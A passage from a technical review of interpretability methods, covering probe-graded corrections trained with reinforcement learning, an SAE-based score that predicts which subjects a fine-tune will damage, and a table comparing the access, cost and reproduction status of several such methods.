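| Corrections resolve the claims they address | 13 |
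| Total | 58 |

Using the trained model without the probes would therefore give a reduction of about 10 percent. The rest depends on running the probes and inserting the corrections while the model writes. Without insertion, the full system achieved a 31 percent reduction. The probes are useful even without reinforcement learning, since the original model achieved about the same reduction when it had the probes and inserted corrections.

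The 58 percent figure also depends on generating 32 versions of each correction and keeping the one that the probe scores highest. Choosing among many versions makes it more likely that a bad correction the probe has overrated will be kept. If the probe overrated 5 percent of bad corrections and all 32 were bad, the chance that it overrated at least one would be $1 - 0.95^{32} \approx 81$ percent. In Goodfire's test, choosing the highest-scoring version still helped slightly overall.

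Goodfire, the method's vendor, estimates that grading a correction with a probe costs about one ninetieth as much as checking it with Gemini. This saving is the method's main attraction, but a developer still has to pay for the Gemini labels at the start.

### Predicting what a fine-tune will damage

Fine-tuning a model on one subject often makes it worse at others. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to predict, before training, which subjects the model's performance will change on. They first put worked examples from the planned training data into the prompt and find the set $S$ of 100 SAE features that change most. With LIMO, a set of 817 maths problems, 57 of these features were also among the 100 that changed most in the actual fine-tuning.

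They then measure how much the same features respond to worked examples $e$ from another subject, averaged over its questions $q$:

$$\text{STS} = \text{mean}_q \sum_{j \in S} \big(z_j(e, q) - z_j(q)\big)^2$$

A high value predicts a large change in the model's score in that subject, but not whether the score will rise or fall. Nearly all the changes were losses. After the maths fine-tune, Qwen2.5-7B lost 9.8 points in engineering, 0.2 in law and even 2.9 in maths. Developers can therefore use the method to identify subjects where fine-tuning may do damage, but not those where it will help.

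The score's correlation with the size of the change was above 0.75 on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues calculated it only for the subjects that had changed most and least, and leaving out the subjects in between tends to inflate a correlation. A probe on the raw activations did not predict the changes, so this is one of the few tasks where SAE features had a clear advantage over a simpler method.

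The prediction can guide the choice of extra data. Zhang and colleagues added 220 engineering and law examples to the maths set, in proportion to the two scores, and the model's performance in the two subjects became more balanced. The prediction was weak for reinforcement learning, because the worked examples did not show which features would change.

A developer could instead simply run the fine-tune and test the result. With 817 examples, that takes less work than training an SAE. Predicting the result becomes worthwhile if a suitable SAE already exists and the developer wants to compare many datasets, or if the planned fine-tune is very large.

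### What each use requires

All of these methods need access to a model's activations, and most need its weights. Developers save the most labour by reusing an SAE that someone else has trained, although such SAEs leave part of the activations unexplained. When a developer knows which concept matters, computing a vector from labelled examples is usually easier, since generating the examples for one concept cost less than a cent in *AxBench*.

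| Use | Access | Labour and computing | Who tested it | Independent reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering with SAE features | Change activations | An SAE; labelling took Jørgensen and Hansen up to a day on one H100 node for most forums | University teams | Low scores with automatic labels: yes. Parity with LoRA: not established |
| Predicting side effects | Change activations | An SAE, 2,048 short texts and trial steering with a few hundred features | Duan | Not established |
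| Repairing code-switching | Train the weights | An SAE, texts in each language and a full fine-tune | Alibaba, which makes the models and SAEs | Not established |
| Safety data for missing features | Train the weights | An SAE with labelled features, and a language model to write examples | Alibaba | Not established |
| Persona vectors | Read activations to screen data, train the weights to prevent a trait | A description of the trait; the model must answer every training prompt | The method's developers, on open models | Not established |
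| Probes as a reward | Train the weights | Thousands of answers labelled with web search, four probes, reinforcement learning | Goodfire, which sells such tools | Not established |
| Predicting damage from a fine-tune | Read activations | An SAE and a few worked examples per subject | The method's developers, at universities and companies | Not established |
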